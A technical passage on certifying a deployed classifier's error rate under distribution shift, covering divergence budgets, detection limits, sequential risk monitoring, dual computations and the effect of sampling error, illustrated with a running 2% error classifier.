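Anderson and colleagues give detection error probabilities for 200 quarters of data on a normally distributed variable whose assumed mean might be slightly wrong. The probability is 24% if the mean is off by 0.1 standard deviations, 7.9% if it is off by 0.2, and 0.2% if it is off by 0.4. The KL divergences over the 200 quarters are 1, 4 and 16 nats respectively, so 50 years of data are barely enough to detect a shift that adds up to 1 nat.

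Economists in this line of work usually pick a robustness setting, find the worst case for one decision problem, and lower the setting if that worst case would be too easy to detect. *Quantifying Ambiguity Bounds Through Hypothetical Statistical Testing* (Balter and Pelsser, 2015) instead fixes the radius beforehand, so it is the same for every problem. A certificate needs the radius fixed first, because otherwise each model would get its own budget.

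Balter and Pelsser count an alternative as plausible if a test with a false-alarm rate of α would miss it with a probability of at least β. They work with financial models in which the alternative adds a drift of at most k, measured in standard deviations, over a future period of length T. With α = 5%, the alarm level has to lie 1.64 standard deviations above the old mean of the test statistic. With β = 20%, the new mean has to lie 0.84 standard deviations above the alarm level. The two means are therefore 2.48 standard deviations apart, which gives

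k = 2.48 / √T

The KL divergence over the whole period is ½k²T, which equals 3.08 nats whatever the period's length. The drift may vary over time and depend on past events, but Balter and Pelsser prove that no drift within the limit is easier to detect than a constant drift at the limit.

KL divergence adds up over independent cases, so a review based on m labelled cases corresponds to a budget of about 3.08/m nats. For the 2% classifier, this gives:

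| Labelled cases in the review | Budget (nats) | Worst-case error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | 0.083 | 9.9% |
| 100 | 0.031 | 6.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.0031 | 3.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.00031 | 2.4% |

The classifier passes at a 10% threshold if each review has at least 37 labelled cases. The normal approximation is slightly optimistic for a sample this small. An alarm set at three or more errors in 37 cases has a 4% false-alarm rate, but it misses a 10% error rate about 27% of the time.

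Dividing the total divergence budget by the number of cases, m, works only for divergences that add across cases, and chi-squared divergence does not. Balter and Pelsser give 468 as the chi-squared divergence that matches a KL divergence of 3.08 nats. With 1,000 cases, the matching chi-squared divergence per case is 0.0062, whereas dividing 468 by 1,000 would give 0.47.

These budgets shrink as data accumulate, like the ones for sampling error, but here the data are future cases. The certificate is worth little if nobody carries out the reviews or acts on them. It also doesn't cover the harm that a large shift does before the next review.

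### A limit that applies to every test

The figure of 3.08 nats comes from a model of small drifts, but a weaker limit holds for any two distributions. Let a be the probability of a false alarm on m cases from P, and b the probability of missing the shift on m cases from Q.

1. For any test, a + b is at least 1 minus the total variation distance between the two samples, each taken as a whole.
2. That distance is at most 1 − ½ exp(−KL), where KL is the divergence between the whole samples. This is the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality.
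3. For m independent cases, that divergence is m · D(Q‖P).

Together these give

a + b ≥ ½ exp( −m · D(Q‖P) )

*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), a paper on assessing the people who label data, sets out the first two steps. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) uses the same inequality to study how many human comparisons an evaluation needs.

With m = 1,000 and a divergence of 0.001 nats, the exponent is −1 and the two error probabilities add up to at least 0.18. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would therefore miss the shift at least 13% of the time. Pinsker's inequality, which *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) applies to a similar problem, raises the minimum sum to 0.29. According to *On f-Divergences* (2018), Pinsker's inequality gives the tighter bound up to a total divergence of about 1.59 nats.

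Even 0.29 is optimistic for the 2% classifier. The worst shift of 0.001 nats raises its error rate to 2.66%. The best test for that shift counts errors in 1,000 labelled cases and raises an alarm at 24 or more. It gives a false alarm 21% of the time and misses the shift 28% of the time, for a total of 0.49.

Real monitors do even worse, because this test is designed for one known Q. Someone who doesn't know Q has to watch for many possible shifts, and each extra check can produce a false alarm. If an analyst tracks 20 groups of cases and wants an overall false-alarm rate of 5%, each group's check is allowed a rate of only 0.25%. Catching a shift 80% of the time then takes about 6.7 nats in total instead of 3.08. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that their test problem is in some ways "too simple", since it compares two equally likely models after a fixed amount of data.

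The formulas therefore give the smallest budget that monitoring could justify. To set a more realistic budget, the analyst can test the actual monitor on simulated shifts of increasing size and use the size of the largest shift it still misses too often.

### Changes that inputs don't reveal

Labels are expensive, so many monitors check only the inputs. Suppose the company with the request classifier moves all refund requests to a different department. Customers send the same messages as before, but the correct answer to some of them has changed. The divergence between the old and new inputs is zero, so a test on inputs is exactly as likely to raise an alarm as it was before the change, and collecting more inputs won't help.

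Input shifts can also be harmless. In *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, Cao (2026) trained an income model on California census data and applied it elsewhere. The average inputs in Washington, DC and in South Dakota differed from California's by similar amounts. The error rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in DC but rose to 27.8% in South Dakota.

*Available Guardrails* shows what both kinds of change cost in practice. The models in this study answer a request only when they seem reliable enough, and the target was for 90% of their answers to be right. This share is the precision, and the share of requests that they answer is the coverage. The CLINC shift took out-of-scope requests from 6.25% to 18.18% of the total, and controlled experiments in *Available Guardrails* raised the share further, to 30%:

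| Response to 30% out-of-scope requests | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old policy | 75.3% | not given |
| Reweight with the true shares | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| Reweight with estimated shares | 86.7% | 68.7% |

Reweighting works here because the change is visible in the inputs, although meeting the target meant leaving more than half of the requests unanswered. In other experiments, the requests stayed the same but a fraction of the confident correct answers became wrong. Reweighting can't correct for this because the inputs don't change. When the fraction was 5%, recalibrating on new labels brought precision back to 91.3%, with coverage of 51.7%. At 10%, no run produced a certificate.

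The monitor in the study labelled 5% of traffic and checked two signals 40 times. Within 2,000 probes, it detected a 2.5% shift of this kind 11.3% of the time. If the probes count all traffic, the monitor had about 100 labels. For the 2% classifier, the same shift would raise the error rate to about 4.5%. With 100 labels and a 5% false-alarm rate, even a test designed for this shift would detect it a little under half the time. Checking two signals 40 times lowers the chance of detection further. A budget tied to this monitor would have to cover shifts larger than 2.5%.

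### Why monitors can't simply measure the divergence

To compare D(Q‖P) with the budget, the analyst has to estimate it from live data by fitting a model of the ratio Q/P, and the estimate is only as good as that model. Counting how often each case occurs under P and Q doesn't work, because a photograph taken in use almost never exactly matches one in the test set.

One popular method trains a neural network f to make the following lower bound as large as possible:

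D(Q‖P) ≥ E_Q[ f ] − ln E_P[ exp(f) ]

McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, point out that very rare cases can dominate the average of exp(f), and that a sample will usually contain none of them. They also prove that if a method makes no assumptions about the distributions, its high-confidence lower bound on the KL divergence can almost never exceed ln N, where N is the number of samples from P. This is true even if the analyst knows Q exactly.

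The proof mixes a little of Q into P:

P′ = (1 − 1/N) · P + (1/N) · Q

Every case is at least 1/N times as common under P′ as under Q, so D(Q‖P′) is at most ln N. With probability at least 1/4, none of the N cases drawn from P′ come from the Q part, and the sample then looks just like one from P. A bound that is valid for P′ must therefore stay below ln N on most samples from P too. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) states a version for samples from both distributions and concludes that the number of samples must grow exponentially with the divergence.

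For 2,000 cases the limit is 7.6 nats, far above the budgets discussed here, so it doesn't prevent a monitor from showing that a shift exceeds 0.05 nats. Confirming that a shift is still within a KL budget is much harder, and no finite sample can do it without further assumptions. If one live case in a billion is of a kind that P can never produce, the KL divergence is infinite, but a few thousand live cases will almost certainly include none of that kind.

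### Tracking the error rate

If labels are available, it is simpler to monitor the error rate. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, developed a test that people can check as often as they like. An ordinary test with a 5% false-alarm rate will sooner or later raise a false alarm if someone repeats it every day. Their method avoids this as follows:

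1. Before deployment, compute an upper confidence limit on the model's original error rate and add a tolerance. Alternatively, use a fixed threshold such as 10%.
2. After each new label, update a lower confidence limit on the error rate in use. This limit comes from a confidence sequence, which is valid at all times simultaneously with a chosen probability.
3. Raise an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the value from the first step.

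The test keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm below the chosen level, however long monitoring continues. It ignores harmless shifts, makes no assumptions about the form of the shift, and works with delayed labels. The loss only has to be bounded, but this rules out cross-entropy.

When the data keep changing, the test tracks the average error rate since monitoring began, so a long good record can hide a recent problem. If the 2% classifier handles 10,000 cases normally and its error rate then jumps to 20%, the average takes another 8,000 cases to reach 10%. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at each point in time and raising an alarm when any of the tests does, although this changes the form of the false-alarm guarantee.

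Detection also takes a lot of labels when the error rate is only slightly too high. Cao considers rules whose probability of a false alarm within the first m cases is at most m/A. If the error rate rises to q and the threshold is r, even a rule that sees every label needs about

ln A / kl(q‖r)

cases to detect it. With A = 1,000,000 and a 10% threshold, this is about 310 cases for an error rate of 20%, and about 6,600 for 12%. If only a fraction b of cases have labels in normal times, and the monitor decides when to request more from past labels alone, waiting for the next label adds at least 1/b cases to a first approximation. That is another 100 cases when b is 1%.

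Monitoring inputs can speed up detection even when only labels can trigger the alarm. In Cao's method, the monitor requests more labels when the inputs shift. On two census tasks with harmful input shifts, monitors that relied on past labels alone took 3.4 to 19.5 times as long to raise an alarm, and the gap was widest when labels were scarcest. The method's dependence on inputs also causes its weaknesses. After the harmless shift in DC, it requested more than 99% of all labels. When errors rose without any change in the inputs, it often raised no alarm within 200,000 cases, so Cao adds a fallback that requests labels regardless of the inputs.

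In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) supplement a small number of true labels with labels predicted by another model. Suppose the predicted labels imply an error rate of 3% across 100,000 requests. On 500 requests with true labels, the actual error rate is 5%, but the predicted labels imply 4%. Adding this one-point difference to the original 3% gives a corrected estimate of 4%. Poor predictions make the estimate noisier, but it remains unbiased and the false-alarm guarantee still holds. Methods that use no true labels need assumptions about the model's calibration, which Zhang and colleagues consider difficult to check.

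### Accepting or rejecting the new inputs

Another line of research builds the check into training. In testable learning with distribution shift, an algorithm receives labelled training data and unlabelled data from the place of use. It either rejects the new data or outputs a predictor with a guarantee. Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, require two properties, each with high probability:

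- If the algorithm accepts, the predictor's error on the new distribution is at most opt + λ + ε.
- If the inputs have the same distribution as in training, the algorithm accepts.

Here opt is the lowest training error that any predictor in the chosen class can achieve, ε is a small allowance, and λ is the lowest sum of training error and new error that a single predictor can achieve. The algorithm checks only for differences that could matter to predictors in the class, so nobody has to choose a divergence budget or estimate a full KL divergence.

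The weak point is λ, which generally cannot be estimated without labels from the new distribution (Stavropoulos, 2026, *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*). Suppose the inputs stay the same but the correct answer changes for 20% of them. The algorithm has to accept, because the inputs haven't changed. Any single predictor's error rates on the two distributions now sum to at least 20%, so λ is at least 20% and the guarantee allows an error rate above 20%, but the user sees only that the algorithm accepted.

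The guarantee is loose even without a shift. If the best predictor has an error rate of 2%, then λ is 4% and the limit is 6% plus ε. Stavropoulos removes the opt term, which lowers the limit to 4% plus ε.

These methods train a new predictor, so they can't certify an existing one. They are also far from usable on large networks. Chandrasekaran and colleagues give a fast algorithm for networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units and bounded training data, but for more general networks the running time can grow exponentially as ε shrinks. An algorithm may reject a harmless shift, since it only has to accept when the input distribution hasn't changed.

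### When a certificate lapses

A certificate needs a rule for when it stops being valid. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) notes that researchers had not yet applied tests of the kind that Podkopaev and Ramdas use to deciding whether the evidence behind an approval is still sufficient, so there is no standard rule to adopt. A sensible one would end the certificate when any of these things happens:

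- **The measured shift exceeds the budget.** With a budget of 0.05 nats and the CLINC evaluation pool as the reference, this happens when out-of-scope requests exceed about 15.2% of traffic. Other variables may have shifted too, but that can only increase the total divergence.
- **The sequential test raises an alarm.** The error rate in use is then probably above the threshold.
- **A scheduled review fails to show that the error rate is below the threshold.** For a 10% threshold, the company could label 200 random recent cases each month and renew the certificate if at most 12 are wrong. A classifier with a 10% error rate would pass about 3% of the time, and one that still had a 2% error rate would almost always pass.

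The monthly review is necessary because the sequential test limits false alarms but not missed detections. If labels stop arriving, the test raises no alarm, but the review fails and the certificate lapses.

An alarm is a reason to take the model out of use. In the other two cases the verdict becomes undecided, and the model may still be working well. The company then needs a new test set from current data and a new certificate computed from it.

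## Computing the certificate and its uncertainty

For the classifier with 2% error and a plain KL budget, the binary formula is enough to compute the certificate. A graded loss, such as a cost in euros, takes many values, and the worst shift weights each one differently. Finding those weights requires a search, as does finding the most damaging way to move inputs. A search can stop before it reaches the worst case, and a finite test set adds sampling error. Either can make a model look more stable than it is.

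### Reducing the KL problem to one number

A test set of 2,000 cases has 2,000 weights to choose, but for KL a search over a single number λ is enough. For any λ of zero or more, define

M(λ) = E_P[ exp(λ · loss) ]

P_λ(z) = P(z) · exp(λ · loss(z)) / M(λ)

P_λ is an exponential tilt of P. A larger λ puts more weight on cases with a high loss, and dividing by M(λ) keeps the total probability at one. The argument then takes three steps:

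1. For any Q, the logarithm of Q/P equals the logarithm of Q/P_λ plus λ · loss − ln M(λ). Averaging over Q gives D(Q‖P) = D(Q‖P_λ) + λ · E_Q[loss] − ln M(λ).
2. The divergence D(Q‖P_λ) is never negative. So if the expected loss under Q is at least r, then D(Q‖P) ≥ λr − ln M(λ).
3. The two sides are equal when Q is P_λ itself and its expected loss is exactly r.

The stability value is therefore

S(r) = sup over λ ≥ 0 of { λr − ln E_P[ exp(λ · loss) ] }

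and the worst distribution is the tilt whose expected loss equals r. This is the dual of the original problem, and Namkoong and colleagues credit it to Donsker and Varadhan. It holds for thresholds between the average loss and the largest possible loss. The inequality in step 2 also gives the worst-case risk, as the smallest value of (ρ + ln M(λ))/λ over all positive λ.

Step 2 holds for every λ, so if the search stops before finding the best one, it gives a number that is too low, but a certificate based on that number is still valid.

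### Searching on a sample

To estimate the stability value, Namkoong and colleagues replace the average over P with the average over the test cases. The model has to run only once on each case, because the search uses only the resulting losses. If only some variables Z may shift, the search uses the estimated conditional risks instead.

The search is easy because the tilted average loss rises steadily with λ. If it is below r, λ is too small, and if it is above r, λ is too large. For the 2% classifier and a 10% threshold, halving the interval each time goes like this:

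| λ | Tilted error rate | λr − ln M(λ), in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 0.0662 |
| 2 | 13.1% | 0.0797 |
| 1.5 | 8.4% | 0.0827 |
| 1.75 | 10.5% | 0.0842 |
| 1.695 | 10.0% | 0.0843 |

The last row matches the binary formula. The first guess, λ = 1, is already enough to certify the classifier for a budget of 0.05 nats.

It is worth testing the code on a loss with a known answer. If the loss follows an exponential distribution with rate σ, so that its average is 1/σ, Namkoong and colleagues give the stability value as

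S(r) = σr − 1 − ln(σr)

With σ = 1 and r = 2, this is 0.307 nats. The best λ is 0.5, and the worst distribution is again exponential, with a mean of 2. An analyst can draw 100,000 losses from the original distribution, run the search, and check that the result is close to 0.307.

This check won't detect overflow bugs, such as when a loss of a million euros makes exp(λ · loss) too large to store. Subtracting the largest loss from every loss and from r before the search prevents overflow without changing the result.

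### When inputs can move as well

The combined measure of Blanchet and colleagues, with a penalty θ₁ for moving inputs and θ₂ for changing their weights, also has a dual with one multiplier, h. For a given h, the best move for each case has the value

V_h(x) = max over x′ of [ h · loss(x′) − θ₁ · ‖x − x′‖² ]

and the stability value is

sup over h ≥ 0 of { h·r − θ₂ · ln E_P[ exp( V_h / θ₂ ) ] }

With an infinite θ₁, this is the KL dual again, multiplied by θ₂. Otherwise every value of h needs its own search for damaging inputs. For a smooth loss such as cross-entropy, the algorithm works as follows:

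1. Start with h = 1 and every input in its original place.
2. Inner search: move each input by several gradient steps that increase h · loss − θ₁ · ‖x − x′‖².
3. Outer search: take one gradient step on h. This raises h if the weighted loss of the moved inputs is below r, and lowers it if the loss is above r.
4. Repeat both searches many times. At the end, weight each moved input in proportion to exp(V_h/θ₂).

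The third step of the published pseudo-code sums over the test cases instead of averaging. This doesn't affect the step on h, but reusing the line to report the final value gives a result that is too low by θ₂ ln n, or about 1.9 for 2,000 cases and θ₂ = 0.25.

The 0-1 loss has no useful gradients, but V_h is simply the larger of h − θ₁d² and zero, where d is the distance from the case to the nearest input with the same label that the model gets wrong. For a linear classifier, d can be calculated geometrically, but for a neural network it requires searching for that input.

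Suppose 8% of all cases are ones that the 2% classifier gets right but that lie 0.1 units from an input it misclassifies, and its other correct cases are far from any such input. With both penalties at 0.4, moving the nearby cases onto misclassified inputs raises the error rate to 10% and gives a divergence of 0.4 × 0.08 × 0.1², or 0.00032. If the inner search misses those inputs, the calculation can only reweight cases, and it returns a stability value of 0.4 × 0.0843, or 0.034, which is about 100 times too high.

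An inner search that falls short always errs in this direction, because it underestimates the damage that a given movement can do. Its result therefore can't certify a model, but it can refute a certificate, since the moved inputs and their weights are a concrete shift. The analyst calculates that shift's actual cost and weighted loss. If the cost is within the budget and the loss is at least r, the model fails on the test sample, however poor the search was.

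Blanchet and colleagues note that the algorithm converges to the true value if the inner search is nearly optimal. This can be guaranteed for some models. If the loss is convex and piecewise linear, as in a linear support vector machine, the whole problem becomes a convex program that standard solvers can handle. If the loss is smooth, the inner problem has a single peak when θ₁ is more than half the product of h and the largest curvature of the loss. Deep networks rarely meet this condition unless θ₁ is so large that inputs can hardly move.

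As evidence that the algorithm works, Blanchet and colleagues show that the weighted loss settles at the chosen threshold, in one case a cross-entropy of 3.0. This confirms that the shift is damaging enough to reach the threshold, but a smaller shift might reach it too. They also found fairly small differences between repeated runs on the same evaluation data. This suggests that random variation in the algorithm has little effect on the result, but every run could miss the same weakness.

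### Certificates that need little access to the model

The KL search needs the loss on every test case. The method of Weber and colleagues for black-box functions needs only the average loss m, its variance v, and an upper limit B on any single loss. For a Hellinger budget ρ, let c = 1 − ρ² and s² = 1 − c². Then

E_Q[loss] ≤ m + 2cs · √v + s² · ( B − m − v/(B − m) )

for budgets with c/s at least √v/(B − m). For larger budgets the bound is simply B.

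With a 0-1 loss, m = p, v = p(1 − p) and B = 1, and the bound is exact. For the 2% classifier and ρ = 0.1 it gives 7.8%, the same worst case as the two-outcome formula. The bound is looser with a graded loss. For example, a model with a loss of 0.1 on a fifth of cases and 0 on the rest also has an average loss of 0.02, and its bound with B = 1 is 0.051. The true worst case is 0.032 if the shift can only reweight existing cases, and 0.041 if new cases with a loss of 1 can appear. The bound covers these new cases, which no finite KL budget does, but it is still above 0.041 because it must also hold for every other model with the same average and variance.

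Kumar and colleagues also treat the model as a black box, but they change how it runs by adding random noise to each input. Their certificate for Wasserstein shifts rests on the overlap between noisy inputs:

1. If two inputs are close together, their noisy versions have similar distributions. The chance of an error on one can differ from the chance on the other by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions.
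2. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation τ and inputs a distance t apart, this limit is ψ(t) = erf( t / (2√2 τ) ), where erf is the error function from statistics.
3. Pair the cases of P with those of Q as in the definition of the Wasserstein distance. The error rates differ by at most the average of ψ over the pairs.
4. The curve ψ bends downwards, so its average is at most its value at the average distance, which the budget limits to ρ.

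The result is

error rate on Q ≤ error rate on P with noise + erf( ρ / (2√2 τ) )

If the classifier's error rate is still 2% under noise with standard deviation τ, its error rate stays below 10% for budgets up to about 0.2τ. The camera maker's guarantee from earlier, a budget of about 0.14 for changes in colour, therefore requires noise with a standard deviation of at least 0.7. Noise of that size typically multiplies or divides a colour channel's strength by about 1.6, and the model has to keep its 2% error rate under these distortions.

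Kumar and colleagues compute a certificate by adding noise once to each sampled image, calculating a 99.9% lower confidence limit on the accuracy, and subtracting ψ(ρ). With 100,000 samples from CIFAR-10, this took about 25 seconds on one graphics card. CIFAR-10 has only 60,000 images, so the samples must include repeats, and so the confidence limit accounts for the random noise but not fully for the choice of images.

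For colour shifts, one version of the method certified an accuracy of 87.1% for every budget. It picks one colour channel at random instead of adding Gaussian noise. A colour shift only multiplies each channel by a constant, so normalising a single channel's brightness removes the effect of the shift. The certified error rate is at most 12.9%, which is too high for a 10% threshold. The certificate also applies only to the model with randomised inputs, so a company that deploys the original model can't use it.

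### Upper bounds, lower bounds and undecided cases

Without added noise, the usual Wasserstein certificate is the Lipschitz bound, the average loss plus L × ρ, where L is the steepest possible slope of the loss. A gradient bound replaces L with a summary of the slopes at the test cases. For the plain Wasserstein distance W₁, that summary is the largest slope at any test case.

The gradient version gives a smaller number, but Chu (2026) points out in *Concave Certificates* that it is only an approximation for small budgets, not an upper bound. The slope of a 0-1 loss is zero everywhere except at the decision boundary, so the gradient version predicts no increase in errors. Because the approximation can be too high or too low, it cannot be used to certify stability or to rule it out.

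Chu's own bound uses a growth curve Δ(t) for each test case, which is the most the case's loss can rise if its input moves by at most t. The upper bound is the height at ρ of the lowest concave curve that lies on or above all the growth curves. No case's loss can rise by more than this concave curve allows, so the average loss can't either. The method doesn't need a finite L, so it also works for losses that jump.

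There is a matching lower bound. The analyst picks a distance t of at least ρ for each case and moves a fraction ρ/t of its weight that far. This uses exactly the budget ρ, and the average loss rises by

average over cases of [ (ρ/t) · Δ(t) ]

Choosing the best t for each case gives the lower bound. This bound comes from an actual shift within the budget, so a lower bound of at least r refutes the certificate. An upper bound below r certifies the model. If neither holds, the result is undecided.

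Suppose that, for the classifier with 2% error, 1% of cases are correct but lie 0.5 units from an input where the answer becomes wrong, and the other 97% that are correct lie 2 units away. The upper bound is then 2% + ρ/0.5, and the lower bound is 2% + 0.01 × ρ/0.5 + 0.97 × ρ/2. In the exact worst case, the nearest cases move first.

| Budget ρ | Lower bound | Exact worst case | Upper bound | Verdict at r = 10% |
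|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 3.5% | 4.3% | 8% | certified |
| 0.10 | 7.1% | 7.8% | 22% | undecided |
| 0.15 | 9.6% | 10.3% | 32% | undecided |
| 0.20 | 12.1% | 12.8% | 42% | refuted |

The upper bound is loose because the few vulnerable cases determine the growth curve for all cases. The classifier is safe at a budget of 0.10 and unsafe at 0.15, but the bounds don't distinguish the two budgets. Reporting "not certified" for both leaves out useful information, since a tighter bound might show that the classifier is safe at 0.10, and a better search for damaging shifts might show that it is unsafe at 0.15.

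For a real network, nobody knows the exact distance from each test case to the nearest input the network gets wrong. An attack that finds such an input gives an upper bound on that distance. This raises the lower bound on the worst-case loss, so an attack can only refute a claim of stability. To certify stability, the analyst needs a proof that the loss can't rise faster than some curve with distance from the test case.

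Chu builds such a curve one layer at a time. If the output of one layer can change by at most F₁(t) when its input moves by t, and the next layer has a limit of F₂, the two together have a limit of F₂(F₁(t)). For some layers, these limits are much lower than the Lipschitz ones. The sigmoid function, for example, maps every number into the range from 0 to 1, so its output can't change by more than 1. If its input moves by 8, the Lipschitz limit on the change in output is 2, while Chu's is 0.96. If its input moves by 0.4, both limits are about 0.1. Chu's method therefore improves most on the Lipschitz limit when earlier layers magnify small changes before they reach the sigmoid.

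Using the Madrid road network, Chu trained a small neural network to predict travel times to the city centre from 1,000 locations. The layer-by-layer bound was lower than the Lipschitz bound at every budget up to 0.001. The gradient figure was sometimes too low and sometimes too high.

The layer-by-layer version doesn't work directly for error rates because it covers every possible input, including those next to the decision boundary, where a tiny movement can raise the loss from 0 to 1. One remedy is to use a loss that equals 1 for wrong answers and falls gradually to 0 as the right answer's lead over the other answers grows. This loss is never below the 0-1 loss, so an upper bound on it is also an upper bound on the error rate. However, right answers with a narrow lead now add to the average loss.

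### Sampling error

So far, the running example has treated the 2% error rate as exact. Suppose it came from 40 errors in 2,000 test cases. The true error rate could be higher, and the binary formula is sensitive to it. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026), a paper on agents whose environment may change, gives the derivative of the binary divergence with respect to its second argument. In the notation used here, it is

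dS/dp = −(r − p) / ( p(1 − p) )

For p = 2% and r = 10%, this is −4.1, so each increase of 0.1 percentage points in the true error rate lowers the stability value by about 0.004 nats.

A one-sided 95% upper confidence limit for 40 errors in 2,000 is about 2.6%. Putting this into the formula instead of 2% lowers the stability value from 0.084 to 0.064 nats. To refute a certificate, the analyst needs the lower limit instead, which is about 1.5% and gives 0.108 nats. The sample therefore supports these verdicts at a 10% threshold:

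- certified for budgets below 0.064 nats
- undecided from 0.064 to 0.108 nats
- refuted for budgets above 0.108 nats

As a result, 2,000 test cases are too few to settle two earlier verdicts, that the classifier passed for the CLINC shift of 0.083 nats and that it failed for a budget of 0.10 nats.

A sample with no errors causes a different problem. No reweighting of right answers can produce a wrong one, so the estimated stability value is infinite. The correction is again an upper confidence limit. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting this to 5% gives

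upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Errors | Test cases | Upper limit on p | S(10%) from the sample | S(10%) from the upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 3.0% | infinite | 0.054 |
| 0 | 2,000 | 0.15% | infinite | 0.33 |
| 40 | 2,000 | 2.6% | 0.084 | 0.064 |
| 400 | 20,000 | 2.2% | 0.084 | 0.078 |

A perfect score on 100 cases thus supports a smaller budget than 40 errors in 2,000.

The derivative also gives a rough rule for the size of the test set. If sampling error should reduce the stability value by no more than δ nats, at 95% confidence, the number of cases needed is about

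n ≈ 2.7 · (r − p)² / ( p(1 − p) · δ² )

For the 2% classifier and δ = 0.01, this is roughly 9,000 cases.

Research on sample sizes for robust training doesn't provide a better rule. *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences* (2026) works out how many examples an algorithm needs to learn a classifier with a low worst-case error rate. It covers a family of divergences that includes chi-squared but not KL. The results hold only up to logarithmic factors, so they can't be turned into a number of test cases. They also concern choosing the best classifier from a class, which is harder than testing an existing one.

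The work points out that the worst-case error can be far more sensitive to ordinary error at some levels than at others, which matters for testing. With a chi-squared budget of 0.1 and a threshold of 1%, the chi-squared formula requires an ordinary error rate below about 0.084%. Showing this takes about 3,600 test cases without an error, compared with 300 to show that the ordinary error rate is below 1%.

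For a graded loss with a known maximum, the fact that every λ gives a valid bound leads to a simple method:

1. Split the test cases in two and find the best λ on the first part.
2. On the second part, calculate an upper confidence limit U for the average of exp(λ · loss).
3. Report λr − ln U as the stability value.

For the running example, with λ fixed at 1.695 and 40 errors among the 2,000 cases in the second part, this gives 0.060 nats, compared with 0.064 from the binary formula. The split is necessary because choosing λ on the same cases would fit it to their noise.

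All these limits assume independent cases. If the 2,000 cases come from 20 hospitals, errors may cluster in a few of them, and the real uncertainty is larger. *Certifiably Robust Model Evaluation in Federated Learning Under Meta-Distributional Shifts* treats each hospital or other data holder as one draw from a wider population of them. It uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far the observed distribution of a quantity can lie from the true one. Suppose that 4 out of 100 hospitals have an error rate above 10%, and that each hospital has enough cases to measure its own rate well. The 95% upper limit on the share of such hospitals is then

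4% + √( ln 20 / (2 × 100) ) ≈ 16%

This covers new hospitals from the same population. The work also gives worst-case versions for a network of hospitals that differs from the original by no more than a Wasserstein or f-divergence budget. As an illustration, the binary formula with a KL budget of 0.05 nats on the mix of hospitals raises the 16% to 29%.

### Long-tailed losses and high thresholds

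If the loss has no maximum, the average of exp(λ · loss), M(λ), may depend mostly on rare cases that the test set doesn't contain. The estimated stability value is then too high because the sample contains too few bad outcomes. The estimate is too high on average even when the loss has a maximum. Because the logarithm is concave, random errors in M(λ) lower ln M(λ) on average, which raises the estimate, and choosing the best λ afterwards can only increase this bias.

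Namkoong and colleagues worked out how fast this error shrinks for losses that are never negative and have tails like those of a gamma distribution. In these tails, the probability of a loss above t falls roughly like exp(−σt), and a shape parameter α between ½ and 1 determines the finer details. Up to logarithmic factors, the error in the stability value shrinks with the number of cases n like

n^( −min( 1/2, α/(σr) ) )

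They proved that no other estimator can do better across this class of distributions. For low thresholds the exponent is ½, the usual rate in statistics, so halving the error takes four times as many cases. Once σr exceeds 2α, the rate gets worse as the threshold rises.

When the loss follows a gamma distribution, its average is α/σ, and the exponent is the smaller of ½ and the average loss divided by the threshold.

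| Threshold, as a multiple of the average loss | Exponent | Extra data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| up to 2 | 0.5 | 4 times |
| 3 | 0.33 | 8 times |
| 5 | 0.2 | 32 times |
| 10 | 0.1 | about 1,000 times |

A threshold of ten times the average cost may be a sensible business limit, but a test set of ordinary size gives little information about how large a shift would be needed to reach that threshold.

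For a fixed threshold, estimation gets harder as σ increases. A larger σ means a safer system, where high losses are less common, so a sample tends to contain fewer of them to estimate from. The same problem arises when a sample contains no errors.

These results don't provide an error bar. The theorem contains a constant that Namkoong and colleagues don't specify, and it assumes that σ is the same for every distribution considered. If σ can vary even slightly, no estimator's expected error can shrink faster than 1/ln n. At that rate, going from a thousand cases to a million only halves the error.

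A 0-1 loss avoids the problem, because exp(λ · loss) can't exceed exp(λ). For costs, an analyst can cap the loss at, say, €1,000 per request and use the split-sample method on the capped values. The certificate then covers the average capped cost. Losses above the cap need the separate limit on severe failures. If the test set contains no such losses, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound on their rate.

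## Testing how far the verdict depends on the choices

A larger test set reduces sampling error, but it doesn't determine whether the budget should be 0.05 or 0.1 nats, or whether 10% is the right threshold. Where people could reasonably disagree about these numbers, the analyst can also compute the verdict for the alternatives and see which ones change it.

### A grid of verdicts

For the classifier with 2% error, the binary formula gives these verdicts at three thresholds and four KL budgets:

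| Threshold | Stability value (nats) | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.016 | certified | refuted | refuted | refuted |
| 10% | 0.084 | certified | certified | refuted | refuted |
| 20% | 0.298 | certified | certified | certified | refuted |

Half of the twelve verdicts are "certified" and half are "refuted", although the classifier is the same throughout. In the bottom right corner, the worst-case error rate is 20.07%, and a budget of 0.298 nats instead of 0.3 would reverse the verdict.

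A percentage error in the threshold affects the verdict more than the same percentage error in the budget. Doubling the budget from 0.05 to 0.1 nats raises the worst-case error rate from 7.8% to 10.9%, and a threshold about 40% higher would offset the increase. Doubling the threshold from 10% to 20% lets the classifier pass with a budget 3.5 times as large.

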